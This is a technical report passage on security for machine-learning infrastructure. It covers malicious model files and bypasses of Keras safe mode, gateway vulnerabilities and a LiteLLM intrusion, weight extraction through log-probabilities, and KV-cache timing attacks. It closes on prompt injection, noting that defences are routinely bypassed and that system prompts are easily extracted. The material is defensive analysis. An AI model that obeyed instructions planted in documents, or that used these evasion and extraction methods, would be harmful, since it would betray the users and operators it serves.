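A clean scan shows that a file contains none of the patterns the scanner checks for, so a scanner that looks only for known attacks misses new ones. Flagging every risky function produces many false alarms, because many functions that attackers use also have legitimate uses. In Zhao and colleagues' first pass, 91.2% of the suspicious function calls were to a single Python function that looks up part of an object by name, and closer inspection found no malicious use of it.

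Some libraries try to make loading files safe, and Keras is the best-documented case of this failing. Its newer files describe a model in JSON, a text format for settings and lists that contains no code. One kind of layer could still carry saved Python code, so Keras added a safe mode, on by default, to block it.

*On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways around this safe mode. The JSON names the components that Keras should build, and Keras looked up those names without properly checking where they led, so a file could name a function outside the library and have Keras call it during loading. Keras 3.9 restricted the lookup to trusted modules, mostly its own, but some of Keras's internal functions were dangerous, including one that a file could use to turn safe mode off.

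Safe mode also failed without any such trick. Keras still accepted an older file format that could contain code, and it silently ignored the safe mode setting when a user loaded one of these files. Google's security team declined to fix this and told the researchers that it "won't treat Keras safe_mode as a security boundary". The Keras developers fixed it in version 3.11.3.

JSON can't run by itself, but a loader that calls whatever function is named in the JSON gives the file's author much the same power as pickle does. Digregorio and colleagues found a related mistake in Skops, a library for sharing scikit-learn models. Before loading a file, Skops shows the user a list of unfamiliar components to approve. In some cases it checked one field of the file and used another, so a user could approve a harmless name while Skops called a different function. Altogether, they found six previously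 unknown vulnerabilities in the two libraries. Their experiments showed that an attacker could publish files exploiting these vulnerabilities without detection by Hugging Face's scanners.

The maintainers have fixed these bugs, but users who relied on the word "safe" before the fixes were exposed without knowing it. In a survey by the same researchers, such wording strongly influenced how secure practitioners felt.

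### Loading only the weights

A more reliable approach is to limit what the loader accepts from the file. In PyTorch's weights-only mode, the loader still reads a pickle file but rebuilds only arrays of numbers and a few basic types of value. It refuses steps that would import other functions. If this restriction works as designed, loading the file can fill in a model's weights (its learned parameters) but can't run the author's code.

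Hugging Face's Safetensors format goes further by leaving out the rebuilding steps. A file lists the name, number type and shape of each array, followed by the numbers. The loader copies the numbers into memory and has no instruction to call a function chosen by the file's author. Zhao and colleagues rated the format as having no known vulnerability to code injection as of 2024. A bug in the loader could still be exploitable, but that risk is much smaller than the risk from a format that calls functions by design.

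Both methods need the architecture from somewhere else. If it is a common design in a library the company already uses, little new trust is needed. If it comes from Python files in the same repository, the company still runs a stranger's code even though the weights are in safetensors. A team should therefore check both the weight format and whether the model loads with trust_remote_code turned off.

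### Monitoring the model as it runs

The group that studied Keras later tried to detect malicious models by their effects on the machine. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that harmless models do very few kinds of things outside their own memory. For example, a PyTorch model that loads from a local file has to read that file but doesn't need to contact a remote server.

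Their method divides a model's use into loading, inference and training, because an action that is normal in one phase may be suspicious in another. A monitor records the program's system calls and translates them into actions such as reading a particular file or starting a process. For each combination of library and phase, the researchers define a set E of expected actions, and the monitor flags an action a when

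**a ∉ E(library, phase)**

They built these sets by running 600 harmless models they had generated and analysing about 1,000 more from Hugging Face. For each new action, an analyst checked that an untrusted model couldn't abuse it. The sets are small, with 4 to 21 entries each. This kind of monitor doesn't require knowledge of how an attack works, and it detected all 31 demonstration attacks in the tests.

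Some of those attacks act only during inference, so a check that stops after loading would miss them. For example, a TensorFlow model can use the library's legitimate functions to read a private file and send it out when someone requests a prediction.

Digregorio and colleagues also ran the monitor on 77,974 model files from Hugging Face. It flagged 23, and manual inspection confirmed that all were malicious. This is strong evidence that the method raises few false alarms, but it doesn't show how many malicious files the monitor missed, because nobody inspected the others. The scan covered only loading, and it excluded about 12% of the files because they needed additional software. The design also covers training, but the researchers didn't evaluate that part.

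They then compared tools on 334 pickle-based models from earlier research. They changed the labels of 21 files from malicious to harmless, so each cell gives the result under the original labels and then under the revised ones.

| Tool | Method | False alarms | Malicious files missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Searches for known patterns | 6.3% / 12.7% | 8.8% / 8.5% |
| PyTorch weights-only mode | Restricts what a file can rebuild | 37.8% / 42.5% | 0% / 0% |
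| PickleBall | Derives restrictions from the library's code | 20.5% / 26.5% | 0% / 0% |
| ModelTracer | Watches for listed suspicious operations | 0.4% / 0.4% | 47.5% / 28.8% |
| The new monitor | Flags anything outside the expected set | 0% / 0% | 26.2% / 0% |

The monitor's perfect score depends on the new labels. Eighteen of the 21 files run only a harmless line of code that prints a message. Relabelling them is defensible if the aim is to detect damage, but a company may also want to know that a stranger's file ran code at all, since the author could replace the message with something worse. The false alarms for weights-only mode also need interpreting, because it refuses complete models by design. That restriction may be acceptable to someone who needs only the weights.

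A malicious model could be written to detect the monitor and run harmlessly during the test, as some ordinary malware does. Digregorio and colleagues don't claim that their tool resists this, though they know of no model file that attempts it. Their current tool is meant for scanning files before use, and they say that continuous monitoring would need a faster way to record system calls.

### Signatures and isolation

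Verifying the publisher's signature detects changes made to a file on a mirror, during the download or in the local cache where libraries store models. But the company must verify the copy it is about to load, since an attacker could change the cached file after an earlier check.

Signatures also help when an attacker gains control of a trusted account or name. Siddiq and colleagues describe attackers who take over a respected maintainer's account and upload a malicious version. If the publisher keeps the signing key separate from the hub account, the intruder can't sign the replacement. Someone who registers a well-known organisation's abandoned name can't sign files with its key either. Zhao and colleagues mention this attack, which resembles buying an expired domain. Signatures only work here if users already know the right key. Hugging Face's verified badges provide less protection, because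 they identify an organisation but don't certify that anyone audited its files.

A model's signature has to cover the configuration and any Python files as well as the weights, or an attacker can change the code without touching the signed weights. Even if it covers all of these, the publisher may have signed malicious code, as SolarWinds did.

Isolation, by contrast, limits what malicious code can do but doesn't show whether the file is safe. The accounting company could start a temporary process with no credentials, no network access and no storage except the downloaded file and an empty output folder. That process would load the model, save its weights in safetensors and shut down. The training job would read only the new file. Any code in the original could run, but it would have no tokens to steal and no connection for sending data out. It could still alter the weights before saving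 them, or attack the kernel that the process shares with the rest of the node.

This conversion doesn't work for a model whose architecture depends on custom code, because that code has to run every time the model answers a question. The company can keep cloud credentials and outside connections away from the inference process, but the code can still read customers' questions. So someone has to read the code and pin that version, or the company has to choose another model.

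### Harmful code and harmful weights

According to Zhou and colleagues, a supply-chain attacker may want to compromise the host machine or plant a backdoor in the model. Only the first goal requires the file to run code. Backdoored weights are ordinary numbers, just as a poisoned training example is inert text, so a loader can read them correctly without doing anything suspicious.

The defences for one problem can therefore miss the other. Because a malicious pickle file does its damage during loading, the model inside it may pass every test of its answers. A backdoored model may pass every file scan, and Digregorio and colleagues deliberately excluded attacks on a model's predictions from what their monitor covers. If the accounting company converts a backdoored pickle file to safetensors, loading the new file won't run the attacker's code, but the model will still have the backdoor because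 its parameters are unchanged.

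## From the user to the inference API

Once the accounting company's model is loaded, its inference server has to accept questions from customers, but strangers can send requests to the same address. The company therefore puts a gateway in front of the server. If the company also pays two commercial providers to answer harder questions, the gateway forwards each request to one of three models and holds the credentials for all of them.

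### One request, step by step

A customer's program sends a question about a tax return together with an API key, a long random string that the company issued to that customer. The request then goes through these steps:

| Step | What happens | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Connection | The program checks the gateway's certificate, and both sides encrypt their traffic | Someone on the network can read the question and copy the key |
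| Authentication | The gateway looks up the key to find out who is calling | Anyone who finds the address can use the model |
| Authorisation | The gateway checks whether this caller may use this model or function | Any customer can change the gateway's settings |
| Quota | The gateway checks the caller's remaining budget, and records the actual cost afterwards | One caller can run up an unlimited bill or occupy every GPU |
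| Parsing | The gateway rejects malformed fields and settings that callers may not choose | A caller's text can reach another program as a command or an address |
| Dispatch | The gateway picks a server and replaces the customer's key with its own credentials | Customers need the providers' keys, or contact the server directly and skip every check |
| Response | The gateway returns the answer, removes internal details and logs the request | Another customer may get the answer, or an error message may reveal how the server works |

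An API key shows only that the caller has a copy of it. The gateway has to process the key before it knows who sent it, so anyone can send input to the code that checks keys. LiteLLM, a popular open-source gateway, had a flaw in this code in 2026. Dholakia and Jaffer, who run the company behind LiteLLM, describe the flaw in *Security Update* as an SQL injection, in which text from a request changes the command that a program sends to its database. The company fixed it in version 1.83.7.

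Quotas are harder to enforce than they look, because a request's cost depends on an answer that doesn't exist yet. A safe gateway assumes the longest answer it allows and admits the request only if

**spent + held + (n_in × p_in) + (n_max × p_out) ≤ B**

B is the caller's budget, "held" is the money set aside for unfinished requests, n_in is the number of input tokens, n_max is the limit on output tokens, and each p is a price per token. Suppose a customer has $1 left and sends 1,000 requests at once, each costing five cents. A gateway that subtracts the cost of each request only after answering it could admit all of them and lose $49.

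Counting requests instead of tokens leaves a similar vulnerability. Zhou and colleagues describe prompts that keep a model writing until it reaches its length limit. In another attack, decoy problems hidden in a web page slowed reasoning models by up to 46 times on one benchmark without changing their answers. The developer may pay for the extra tokens even though someone else wrote the page.

Customers have the opposite problem, because they can't check the provider's meter. In Zhou and colleagues' notation, honest billing for a request x requires

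**c(S, x) = π(τ_S(x))**

where c is the amount billed by the service S, τ_S(x) is the number of tokens it actually used and π is the published pricing rule. Reasoning models use hidden tokens that customers pay for but never see, often more than ten times as many as the answer contains. Customers have somewhat better ways to check which model they're getting. An audit in 2024 compared 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models with the weights Meta had released, and found that 11 gave a different distribution of answers. That doesn't prove fraud, since a provider might have compressed the model to save memory, but customers didn't get quite the model Meta had published. This test needs the original weights, so it can't confirm the identity of a closed model, and it can't verify a bill.

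### What a gateway can do

A caller should be able to ask questions within a budget, but the gateway can spend money at every provider it is connected to. TechRadar's *Security flaws found in top open source AI gateway* reports that LiteLLM supports about 140 providers. Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* lists what an attacker who took over the server could reach, including the administrator's master key, the database password and every configured provider key. LiteLLM encrypts the provider keys in its database, which protects them if only the database is stolen. But the secret that decrypts them is on the same host, so the encryption doesn't protect them from an attacker who can run code on the gateway.

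Check Point, a security company, found two flaws in LiteLLM that show how a caller can gain this authority. The first was a missing authorisation check. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2597* (2026), any logged-in user could change the gateway's configuration and make it load their own Python code. ITPro's *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft* adds that this included users with read-only access.

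The second flaw let a caller choose where the gateway sent a request. The gateway attached its provider key to the request, so an attacker could get the key by giving the address of their own server. This is a confused deputy problem, because the caller had no right to the key but controlled where the gateway sent it. The flaw's severity score was 5.3 out of 10, compared with 8.7 for the first, which seems low for a flaw that lets an attacker steal a paid provider key. LiteLLM says it fixed the first flaw in version 1.83.0, but Check Point recommends 1.83.9 or later, which fixes both.

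Credentials can also leak through a gateway's records. In March 2026, LiteLLM reported that a custom safety filter could copy users' authorisation headers, including API keys, into spending logs and monitoring systems. Some staff who were allowed to read those logs had no right to use the keys.

LiteLLM's later repairs suggest that these weren't isolated mistakes. *August Townhall Updates*, by Dholakia and Jaffer, lists 79 security fixes in one month, including 25 for access control, 23 for credentials or other private data, and 10 for quotas and spending limits. LiteLLM had recently hired auditors and started paying outsiders to report bugs, so the total doesn't show that it is worse than other gateways.

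### The attack on a LiteLLM gateway

*When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) describes an intrusion into one LiteLLM gateway that Microsoft investigated. Microsoft (2026) has high confidence that the attackers got in through the gateway's exposed interface, but says only that the evidence is consistent with two particular flaws.

One of those flaws was in a function that tested a connection to an outside tool before saving it. The user could supply the command that starts the tool, and the gateway ran it. GitLab's *CVE-2026-42271* (2026) explains that the gateway checked for a valid API key but not for the caller's role, and ran the command with its own privileges. A customer with permission to ask questions could therefore run programs on the server.

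In April 2026, LiteLLM assured users that attackers couldn't reach this function without a valid key. The other flaw undermined that assurance. An attacker could bypass authentication on some deployments by manipulating the Host header, the part of a web request that names the site it is meant for. LiteLLM says a deployment was vulnerable only if it met three specific conditions. Together, the two flaws could let someone without an account run code as the gateway.

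The attackers first read the gateway's environment variables and sent out the provider keys, the master key and the database connection details. They then downloaded programs disguised as system services, looked for other intruders' cryptocurrency miners, removed those intruders' scheduled jobs and prepared the machine to mine for themselves. They also used the connection details to open the gateway's database and copy its model settings and virtual keys, which a gateway issues to its own callers. Finally, they added a login key to a service account so that they could return after the company patched the gateway.

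Microsoft reconstructed this from records of the machine's processes and network connections. The earliest useful sign was that the gateway had started command shells and Python interpreters, which it doesn't need to forward requests. Later signs included programs reading the gateway's secrets and connections to bare IP addresses. Microsoft warns that any one of these may be ordinary maintenance and advises looking for them in combination. The monitor that Digregorio and colleagues built for model files also looks for actions outside a program's normal work.

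Attackers have also targeted other systems of this kind. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Darktrace, a security company, had found someone mining cryptocurrency on a LiteLLM server in June. The server also had permission to use Amazon's hosted models, and that access could have been worth more than the mining. Microsoft also describes an attack on RAGFlow, a platform that retrieves documents for language models, in which the intruder changed the code that saves provider keys so that it sent him a copy of every new key. If the company had replaced its keys without removing that code, he would have received the replacements too.

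Microsoft recommends guarding gateways as closely as an organisation's most sensitive stores of secrets. Its advice includes giving each team a virtual key with a spending limit, moving provider keys out of environment variables into a managed store, and allowing outbound connections only to approved services. An attacker who controls the gateway can still get keys from the managed store, because the gateway must be able to fetch them. Restricting outbound connections is probably more useful than the managed store. It would block the simplest ways of sending stolen keys out and stop Check Point's redirected requests from reaching an attacker's server.

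### Behind the front end

An inference server is often several programs. A front end receives requests from the network, and worker processes load the model and compute the answers. They exchange a lot of data, so developers use fast channels such as shared memory, which both programs can read and write directly. Workers often accept whatever arrives on these channels because the developers assume that only the front end can send it.

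Wiz's *Breaking NVIDIA Triton* describes how this assumption failed in Triton, NVIDIA's open-source inference server. Triton's Python backend used a block of shared memory whose name outsiders were not supposed to know, but an oversized request could trigger an error message that contained the name. A documented feature also let clients name a block of shared memory for their inputs and outputs, and Triton didn't check whether the block belonged to the client. A client could therefore supply the leaked name and have Triton read and write the backend's memory.

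The client still had permission only to use the public interface, but Triton used its own access to the memory on the client's behalf. That memory held control messages as well as data. According to Wiz, an attacker with no account might be able to use it to take over the server, steal models, read users' requests and change answers. Wiz outlined ways to get from altered memory to running code but withheld the details, so outsiders can't fully judge that step from what it published.

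NVIDIA released a fix in version 25.07 on 4 August 2025, 81 days after Wiz reported the problem. One of the researchers said there was no evidence at the time that anyone had exploited the flaws (Dataconomy, 2025). Hiding the name from error messages would have removed only the first step, and an attacker might have learned it some other way, so the server also needs to check who owns the memory.

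A simpler version of the mistake spread through several inference engines. *ShadowMQ* (Lumelsky, 2025) traces a group of vulnerabilities to the use of pickle with ZeroMQ, a library for passing messages between programs. As with model files, unpacking a pickle message can run code chosen by its sender. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the engines unpacked these messages from network connections that required no authentication. The developers had treated the connections as internal, but anyone who could reach one could run code with the engine's permissions.

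The problem began in Meta's Llama framework, and other projects copied the code. One file in SGLang carries a note that its authors adapted it from vLLM, and Modular's server borrowed from both. A company that ran two of these engines so as not to depend on either could have had the same hole in both. In November 2025 the repairs stood as follows:

| Project | Repair |
|---|---|
| Meta's Llama framework | Fixed in October 2024 |
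| NVIDIA TensorRT-LLM | Fixed in version 0.18.2 |
| Modular Max Server | Fixed |
| vLLM | Flaw remained in the old engine, but a new engine became the default |
| SGLang | Incomplete fixes |
| Microsoft's Sarathi-Serve | No fix |

A firewall around the workers helps, but any program inside it can still send them messages. A better fix is to use a message format that can't call functions and have the workers authenticate the sender. The workers should still check each message's contents, because an attacker who controls the front end can send authenticated messages.

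### Reachable and exploitable

Researchers usually count exposed model servers by sending a harmless request to many internet addresses and looking for replies typical of a particular program. If a server lists its models or responds to a prompt without requiring a key, strangers can probably use it at the owner's expense. This is an authentication failure, but it doesn't mean they can run code on the machine or read other users' data.

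LiteLLM's flaws show how large the difference between reachable and exploitable servers can be. The tool-testing flaw affects versions from 1.74.2 up to, but not including, 1.83.7 (The Hacker News, 2026). A scan that finds a gateway in that range doesn't show whether a stranger can exploit it, because the stranger also needs either a valid key or a configuration that lets them bypass authentication. Another LiteLLM flaw affected only deployments where the operator had enabled a login method that is off by default. Some servers in a scan may also be decoys. A count of reachable servers is therefore best read as the number an attacker could try to exploit.

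Decoys, or honeypots, record what attackers attempt. eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes a 90-day study in which Wiz recorded sustained attacks, including cryptocurrency mining, on decoy versions of LiteLLM and several other AI services. On 7 November 2026, decoys run by the Shadowserver Foundation received 167 connections related to the tool-testing flaw alone, according to the vulnerability database GCVE (2026). The US cybersecurity agency CISA had added the flaw to its catalogue of actively exploited vulnerabilities five months earlier. The daily average was 65 connections over the previous 90 days but 29 over the previous 30, so attempts seem to have become less frequent.

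These figures show that attackers are looking for exposed gateways, so a company can't rely on nobody knowing its server's address. They don't show how many real companies lost anything, because an attacker may try the same decoy many times, or try it without checking whether it runs a vulnerable version.

### Stolen keys and the bills they cause

An attacker who has a valid API key doesn't need a flaw in the gateway. He can use the model as its owner would, and the provider bills the owner. If a key allows r tokens a minute at price p, and its owner takes T minutes to notice the theft, the loss is at most

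**r × p × T**

A stolen key that allows a million output tokens a minute at $10 per million could cost its owner $14,400 a day, or $432,000 in 30 days. A strictly enforced budget of $500 would cap the loss, but the owner's application would also stop working once the thief had spent it.

Dark Reading's *LLM Hijackers Quickly Incorporate DeepSeek API Keys* reports a rough estimate by the security company Sysdig that round-the-clock use of GPT-4 could cost an account holder more than half a million dollars. Prices have changed since that estimate was made in early 2025. Thieves often resell access through a proxy that spreads requests over many stolen keys. One such proxy held 55 keys for DeepSeek's models alone. If it spread requests equally, each victim would see less than 2% of the traffic, which might look like ordinary growth. Spending alerts set for sudden jumps are therefore a weak defence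 against pooled keys. Restricting each key to particular models and network addresses, as well as to a budget, is safer.

Someone who steals an API key can do more than run up the owner's bill. Xakep's *Microsoft подала в суд на хакеров, злоупотребляющих Azure AI* (2025) covers a lawsuit in which Microsoft accused a group of systematically stealing Azure API keys from its customers, including several American companies. The group allegedly sold access through its own software, which people used to generate thousands of harmful images. Those requests appeared in Microsoft's records as coming from the companies that owned the keys. It was unclear how the group had collected the keys, though Microsoft said the group's tools used credentials found on public websites.

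In October 2026, one exposed key led to the theft of many others. The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* relays the project's own investigation. In May, someone at LiteLLM had published a configuration file containing the master key to an experimental service. The team noticed and marked the exposed keys for revocation, but nobody revoked the master key. In October an attacker used it to enter the service and found a token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's code repositories. He then stole tokens from two engineers and used one to start a release and the other to approve it. LiteLLM had recently relaxed a rule that required approval from an account tied to a particular device.

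LiteLLM's own systems built, signed and published the malicious version, so its signature was as genuine as the one on SolarWinds' altered software. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that the code ran whenever Python started, even if no program used LiteLLM, and searched for cloud logins and AI keys. The package was available for less than two hours and received about 49,000 downloads. Automated systems often download the same package repeatedly, so this figure isn't a count of victims. About four and a half hours after the release, the attacker was testing which AI models could be reached with stolen Amazon credentials.

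The case also shows the limits of requiring two approvals. The release system treated tokens from two engineers as proof that two people had agreed, but one attacker held both tokens. An approval tied to a physical device would have been harder to fake. Revoking the master key in May would have closed the attacker's original route and been much simpler than any of the later repairs.

### What the interface reveals about the model

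An inference API reveals information about its model to callers, even when the server's operator is honest and bills correctly. Some interfaces return log-probabilities, which show the probability the model assigned to each of several possible next tokens. Developers use them to measure a model's confidence or rank answers. In 2024, Nicholas Carlini and other researchers used them to recover part of the weights of production models.

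At each step, a language model summarises the text so far as a vector h of d numbers. Its last layer, the projection layer, multiplies this vector by a matrix W to give a score for every token in the vocabulary:

**z = W h**

If there are V possible tokens, z contains V scores, but they all depend on the d numbers in h. V might be 100,000 and d only 4,096. An attacker who collects n such score vectors, with n larger than d, can place them side by side in a matrix Z. If H contains the corresponding hidden vectors, then

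**Z = W H, so rank(Z) ≤ d**

The rank is the number of independent directions in the data. With enough varied prompts, it stops rising at d, which reveals the model's width. A standard matrix factorization then gives the attacker W × G, which is the projection layer W up to a change of coordinates given by an unknown invertible d × d matrix G.

The interface doesn't normally return all 100,000 scores. It gives log-probabilities for a few of the likeliest tokens:

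**ℓ_i = z_i − log Σ_j exp(z_j)**

But some interfaces let callers set a logit bias, an amount added to a chosen token's score. A large enough bias puts an unlikely token in the list. The attacker includes the same reference token every time, subtracts the known biases and compares the other tokens with the reference. The sum in the formula is the same for every token in one response, so it cancels out in the comparison. If each response shows four new tokens and the reference, recovering one full vector takes about 25,000 requests, and recovering 4,096 vectors takes about 100 million. Each request needs only a very short prompt and one output token, so the total cost can still be low.

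According to Zhou and colleagues, the attack recovered the projection layer of some OpenAI production models for less than $20. They estimated that doing the same to GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost less than $2,000. The projection layer isn't enough to copy a model, because the layers that compute h remain secret. But the attack showed that callers could recover actual weights through an interface that worked as designed, using requests that could all have come from a paying customer with permission to use both features.

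Providers later restricted log-probabilities and logit bias, which was sensible because the attack needs precise scores for many tokens and ordinary text doesn't supply them. In Zhou and colleagues' survey, which searched for work up to June 2026, the attacks that recover weights exactly still depend on log-probabilities. Restricting log-probabilities also protects prompts, because researchers have reconstructed a prompt from next-token probabilities alone.

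Users can still learn about a model from its text alone. One method distinguished 42 model versions with more than 95% accuracy after eight exchanges, and knowing the version could help an attacker choose a technique that works on it. Companies can also train a cheaper model on another model's answers, though one study found that these imitations mostly picked up the original's style and little of its knowledge or ability. A rate limit slows large-scale copying but can't prevent identification from eight exchanges.

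A provider that hides log-probabilities to protect its weights also makes its service harder for honest customers to audit. The scores from one model all lie in the same d-dimensional space, so a customer with access to enough of them can tell when the provider has changed the model. Log-probabilities can also help check whether a reseller has substituted a cheaper model, although small numerical differences between machines complicate the comparison.

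## Customers and instructions sharing one model

The accounting company's gateway can distinguish between customers, but one inference server then processes their requests together. Each request also combines text from several people, because the application puts its own instructions, the customer's question and any fetched documents into one prompt.

### Batching and the key-value cache

A language model first processes the whole prompt and produces the first token of the answer, then generates the remaining tokens one at a time. To use a GPU efficiently, servers batch requests, processing tokens from several customers together. One customer's heavy request can therefore slow down another's.

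For every token, the model computes two sets of numbers, called keys and values, that it uses to process later tokens. The server stores them in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing them for each new token. Many servers keep them after the request ends. If a later prompt starts with exactly the same tokens, the server reuses the stored numbers and processes only the rest, so the answer starts sooner. The match has to begin at the first token because each token's keys and values depend on all the tokens before it. If one word near the top changes, the server must recompute everything after it.

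The savings are large because applications send the same long instructions with every question. On most of its recent models, OpenAI charges 1.25 times the normal input price to store an opening and a tenth of the normal price to reuse it. Over ten requests, the shared opening therefore costs 2.15 times the normal price of processing it once, instead of ten times.

### What a quick reply reveals

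A simple model of the delay is

**time to first token ≈ a + b × u**

Here u is the number of tokens the server still has to process, b is the time per token and a is a fixed delay. In *Governing the KV Cache*, Addagada (2026) timed a model with 7 billion parameters on one NVIDIA A100 GPU. A 2,119-token opening took 149.6 milliseconds when it was new and 32.8 milliseconds when the server had already stored it. If almost nothing was left to compute in the second case, a is about 33 milliseconds and b is about 0.055 milliseconds per token. These estimates are rough because they rest on two data points, and real networks and queues add noise.

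Suppose the accounting assistant's prompts start with fixed instructions, followed by a document the customer attaches and then a question. One customer is considering buying a small firm and attaches its published accounts, which are 2,000 tokens long. A rival attaches the same accounts with a different question of 20 tokens. If all customers share a cache, the server has only the question left to process:

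**33 + 0.055 × 20 ≈ 34 milliseconds**

If nobody had sent the accounts recently, it would have to process 2,020 tokens:

**33 + 0.055 × 2,020 ≈ 144 milliseconds**

The rival can infer from a quick reply that somebody else is studying the firm. The reply doesn't reveal who, though in a small market that may be easy to guess. The rival gets only one clean measurement, because the test itself puts the accounts in the cache.

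The same method can test a guess about a private detail. If a standard form starts with a client's name and continues with 2,000 tokens of fixed text, a correct guess saves about 110 milliseconds. If the name comes last, it saves little. vLLM, a common inference engine, stores text in blocks of 16 tokens by default, and one extra block saves less than a millisecond, which network noise could easily hide. OpenAI advises developers to put user-specific text at the end so that more of the prompt is reusable, which also weakens the timing signal.

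Recovering unknown text is much harder than checking a guess. Addagada calculates that 16 unknown tokens have about 10^83 possible combinations, while an eight-digit account number in a known template has only 10^8. Checking one number takes a single request if noise is ignored.

Some attacks have recovered whole prompts in experiments. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) cites success rates of 95% to 99% for the PromptPeek attack, which needed 148 to 306 requests per token. But in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) couldn't extract prompts token by token in practice, because they couldn't reliably detect one additional stored token and a single wrong token makes the rest of the attack fail. This fits the timing model, in which one token changes the delay by about a twentieth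 of a millisecond. The more realistic threat to a commercial service is therefore an attacker checking a specific guess about a prompt.

### Audits of commercial services

Gu and colleagues tested 17 providers in September and early October 2024. One account sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters, and another sent a prompt with the same first 95%. They compared the second account's response times with those for entirely new prompts, using 250 measurements of each kind and a very strict statistical threshold. They detected caching at eight providers, seven of which shared a cache among all users of at least one model.

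At least five providers made changes after the researchers contacted them, such as no longer sharing caches between organisations. OpenAI's chat model already kept organisations' caches separate, but one of its embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for searching, did not until OpenAI fixed it. A negative result in this audit doesn't prove that a provider had no cache. DeepSeek's API, for example, reported reused tokens, but its response times showed no difference. DeepSeek kept each user's cache separate.

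A newer audit, *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026), tested OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks in November and December 2025 and found no sharing between accounts that called them directly. But when the same kind of requests went through OpenRouter, a gateway that resells access to many models using its own credentials, sharing appeared between OpenRouter's users at all three providers. At Fireworks it showed in the timing. Groq's responses directly reported reused tokens. OpenAI's did too, but for only 4.8% of cross-account requests. The sharing disappeared when users supplied their own provider keys through OpenRouter.

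The providers had correctly checked OpenRouter's key but assumed that everyone using one organisation's key could safely share a cache. The accounting company creates the same problem when its gateway replaces customers' keys with its own. Fahey tested only one model at each provider, but any gateway that pools credentials could have this problem.

Gateways can now separate their users in some ways. OpenAI lets a developer give each customer a different cache key and says this helps prevent customers from probing one another's prompts. Fahey described an earlier version of this feature as a routing hint that didn't guarantee isolation. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* says its own API separates caches by workspace, a subdivision of an organisation's account. Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud, which also offer Claude, separate caches only by organisation, so a reseller there can't use workspaces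 to separate its customers' caches.

### The cost of separate caches

Giving each customer a separate cache is the simplest defence. Servers label a stored block with a hash of its tokens and the previous block's label. Addagada's design adds a secret value for each customer, σ, to the first hash:

**h₀ = H(σ, first block), and h_j = H(h_(j−1), block j)**

Every later label depends on the first, so identical prompts from two customers never get matching labels. But the server then has to process and store the same fixed instructions once per customer.

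Chu and colleagues propose selective sharing instead. Their system, SafeKV, treats each new block as private until a detector finds nothing sensitive in it. The detector first checks for simple patterns, then passes the remaining text to a small language model and sends difficult cases to the main model.

Addagada also suggests adding the secret only where customers' prompts begin to differ, so that everyone shares the fixed instructions. *Mirage* (Yan and Zhang, 2026) keeps the whole cache shared but counts how many different continuations people try after a sensitive opening. Once the count passes a limit, the gateway delays replies so that a match looks like a miss.

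| Approach | Reported cost or benefit | What may still leak |
|---|---|---|
| Separate cache per customer | First token 50% later on Qwen-235B and 118% later on DeepSeek-R1, in multi-turn chat | Delays caused by sharing a batch |
| Selective sharing | 12% and 34% later in the same tests | Sensitive text that the detector misses |
| Shared instructions, separate remainder | Estimated to keep 93% of the time saved, with 2,000 shared tokens and 119 private ones | Anything private in the shared part |
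| Shared cache with delayed replies | Up to 1.6 times the throughput of isolation | Guesses made before the limit |

The first two rows come from tests by Chu and colleagues, which also gave selective sharing 1.36 to 2.66 times the throughput of separate caches. Yan and Zhang measured a similar penalty for isolation, about 45% on a model with 14 billion parameters. Both groups were promoting alternatives to isolation, and the penalty depends heavily on the workload. For short single requests, Chu and colleagues found little difference between the methods. Gu and colleagues expected separate caches to keep much of the benefit because different users rarely send prompts with the same long opening. That is plausible for personal chats, but not for an application that sends the same instructions with every customer's question.

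SafeKV stopped attackers from telling matches from misses in more than 94% of test periods on average, which leaves some risk for very sensitive data. Its monitor should make a block private again when access looks suspicious, but Chu and colleagues describe the trigger as an unusually high ratio of users to matches in one passage and an unusually low one in another. For delayed replies, Yan and Zhang assume that an attacker needs many guesses to recover a secret, but the rival in the takeover example needs only one. The provider would also have to stop reporting reused tokens and discounting them on the bill, since either would reveal a match without the attacker having to time replies.

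For the accounting company, sharing only its own instructions looks like the best compromise, because it gives up little speed and doesn't rely on software to recognise every kind of private text. Addagada estimated the 93% figure from his timings but has not tested the design.

### One sequence of tokens

Separate caches don't protect the boundary between text from different sources in one prompt, and the model has no way to enforce that boundary. The accounting application can mark which text came from its developer, the customer or a web page, but the markers are also tokens in the same sequence. The model uses the whole sequence to calculate the probability of each possible next token, and nothing in that calculation checks who wrote a passage and stops it from overriding another.

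An operating system can block a program from writing to a file without checking what the file contains, but a model can't ignore the contents of a web page when the customer wants an answer based on it. The model should use facts from the page without following instructions in it, and telling the two apart requires understanding the text.

According to Zhou and colleagues, models trained to rank instructions are usually taught to put the developer's first, then the user's, then text returned by tools. StruQ and SecAlign reserve special markers for untrusted text and train the model to ignore instructions between those markers. Jatmo trains a model for one task without teaching it to follow instructions in general, which leaves an attacker less to exploit but makes the model useless for other tasks.

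This training makes disobedience less likely but doesn't rule it out. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and attempts are independent, an attacker who makes n attempts succeeds at least once with probability

**1 − (1 − p)^n**

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attackers can do better by learning from their failures. Zhou and colleagues cite one study in which attacks got past all eight defences tested against instructions hidden in documents, with success rates above 50% for each. In a second study, attacks got past all twelve defences tested, with success rates above 90% for most, although the original evaluations had mostly reported rates near zero. Using a second model as a filter has the same weakness, because the attacker can write text that gets past both models.

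The same problem affects the developer's own instructions. Users have extracted them from commercial products with simple requests, so a developer shouldn't put passwords or other customers' details there, even with an order to the model to keep them secret.

### A document assistant that reads mail

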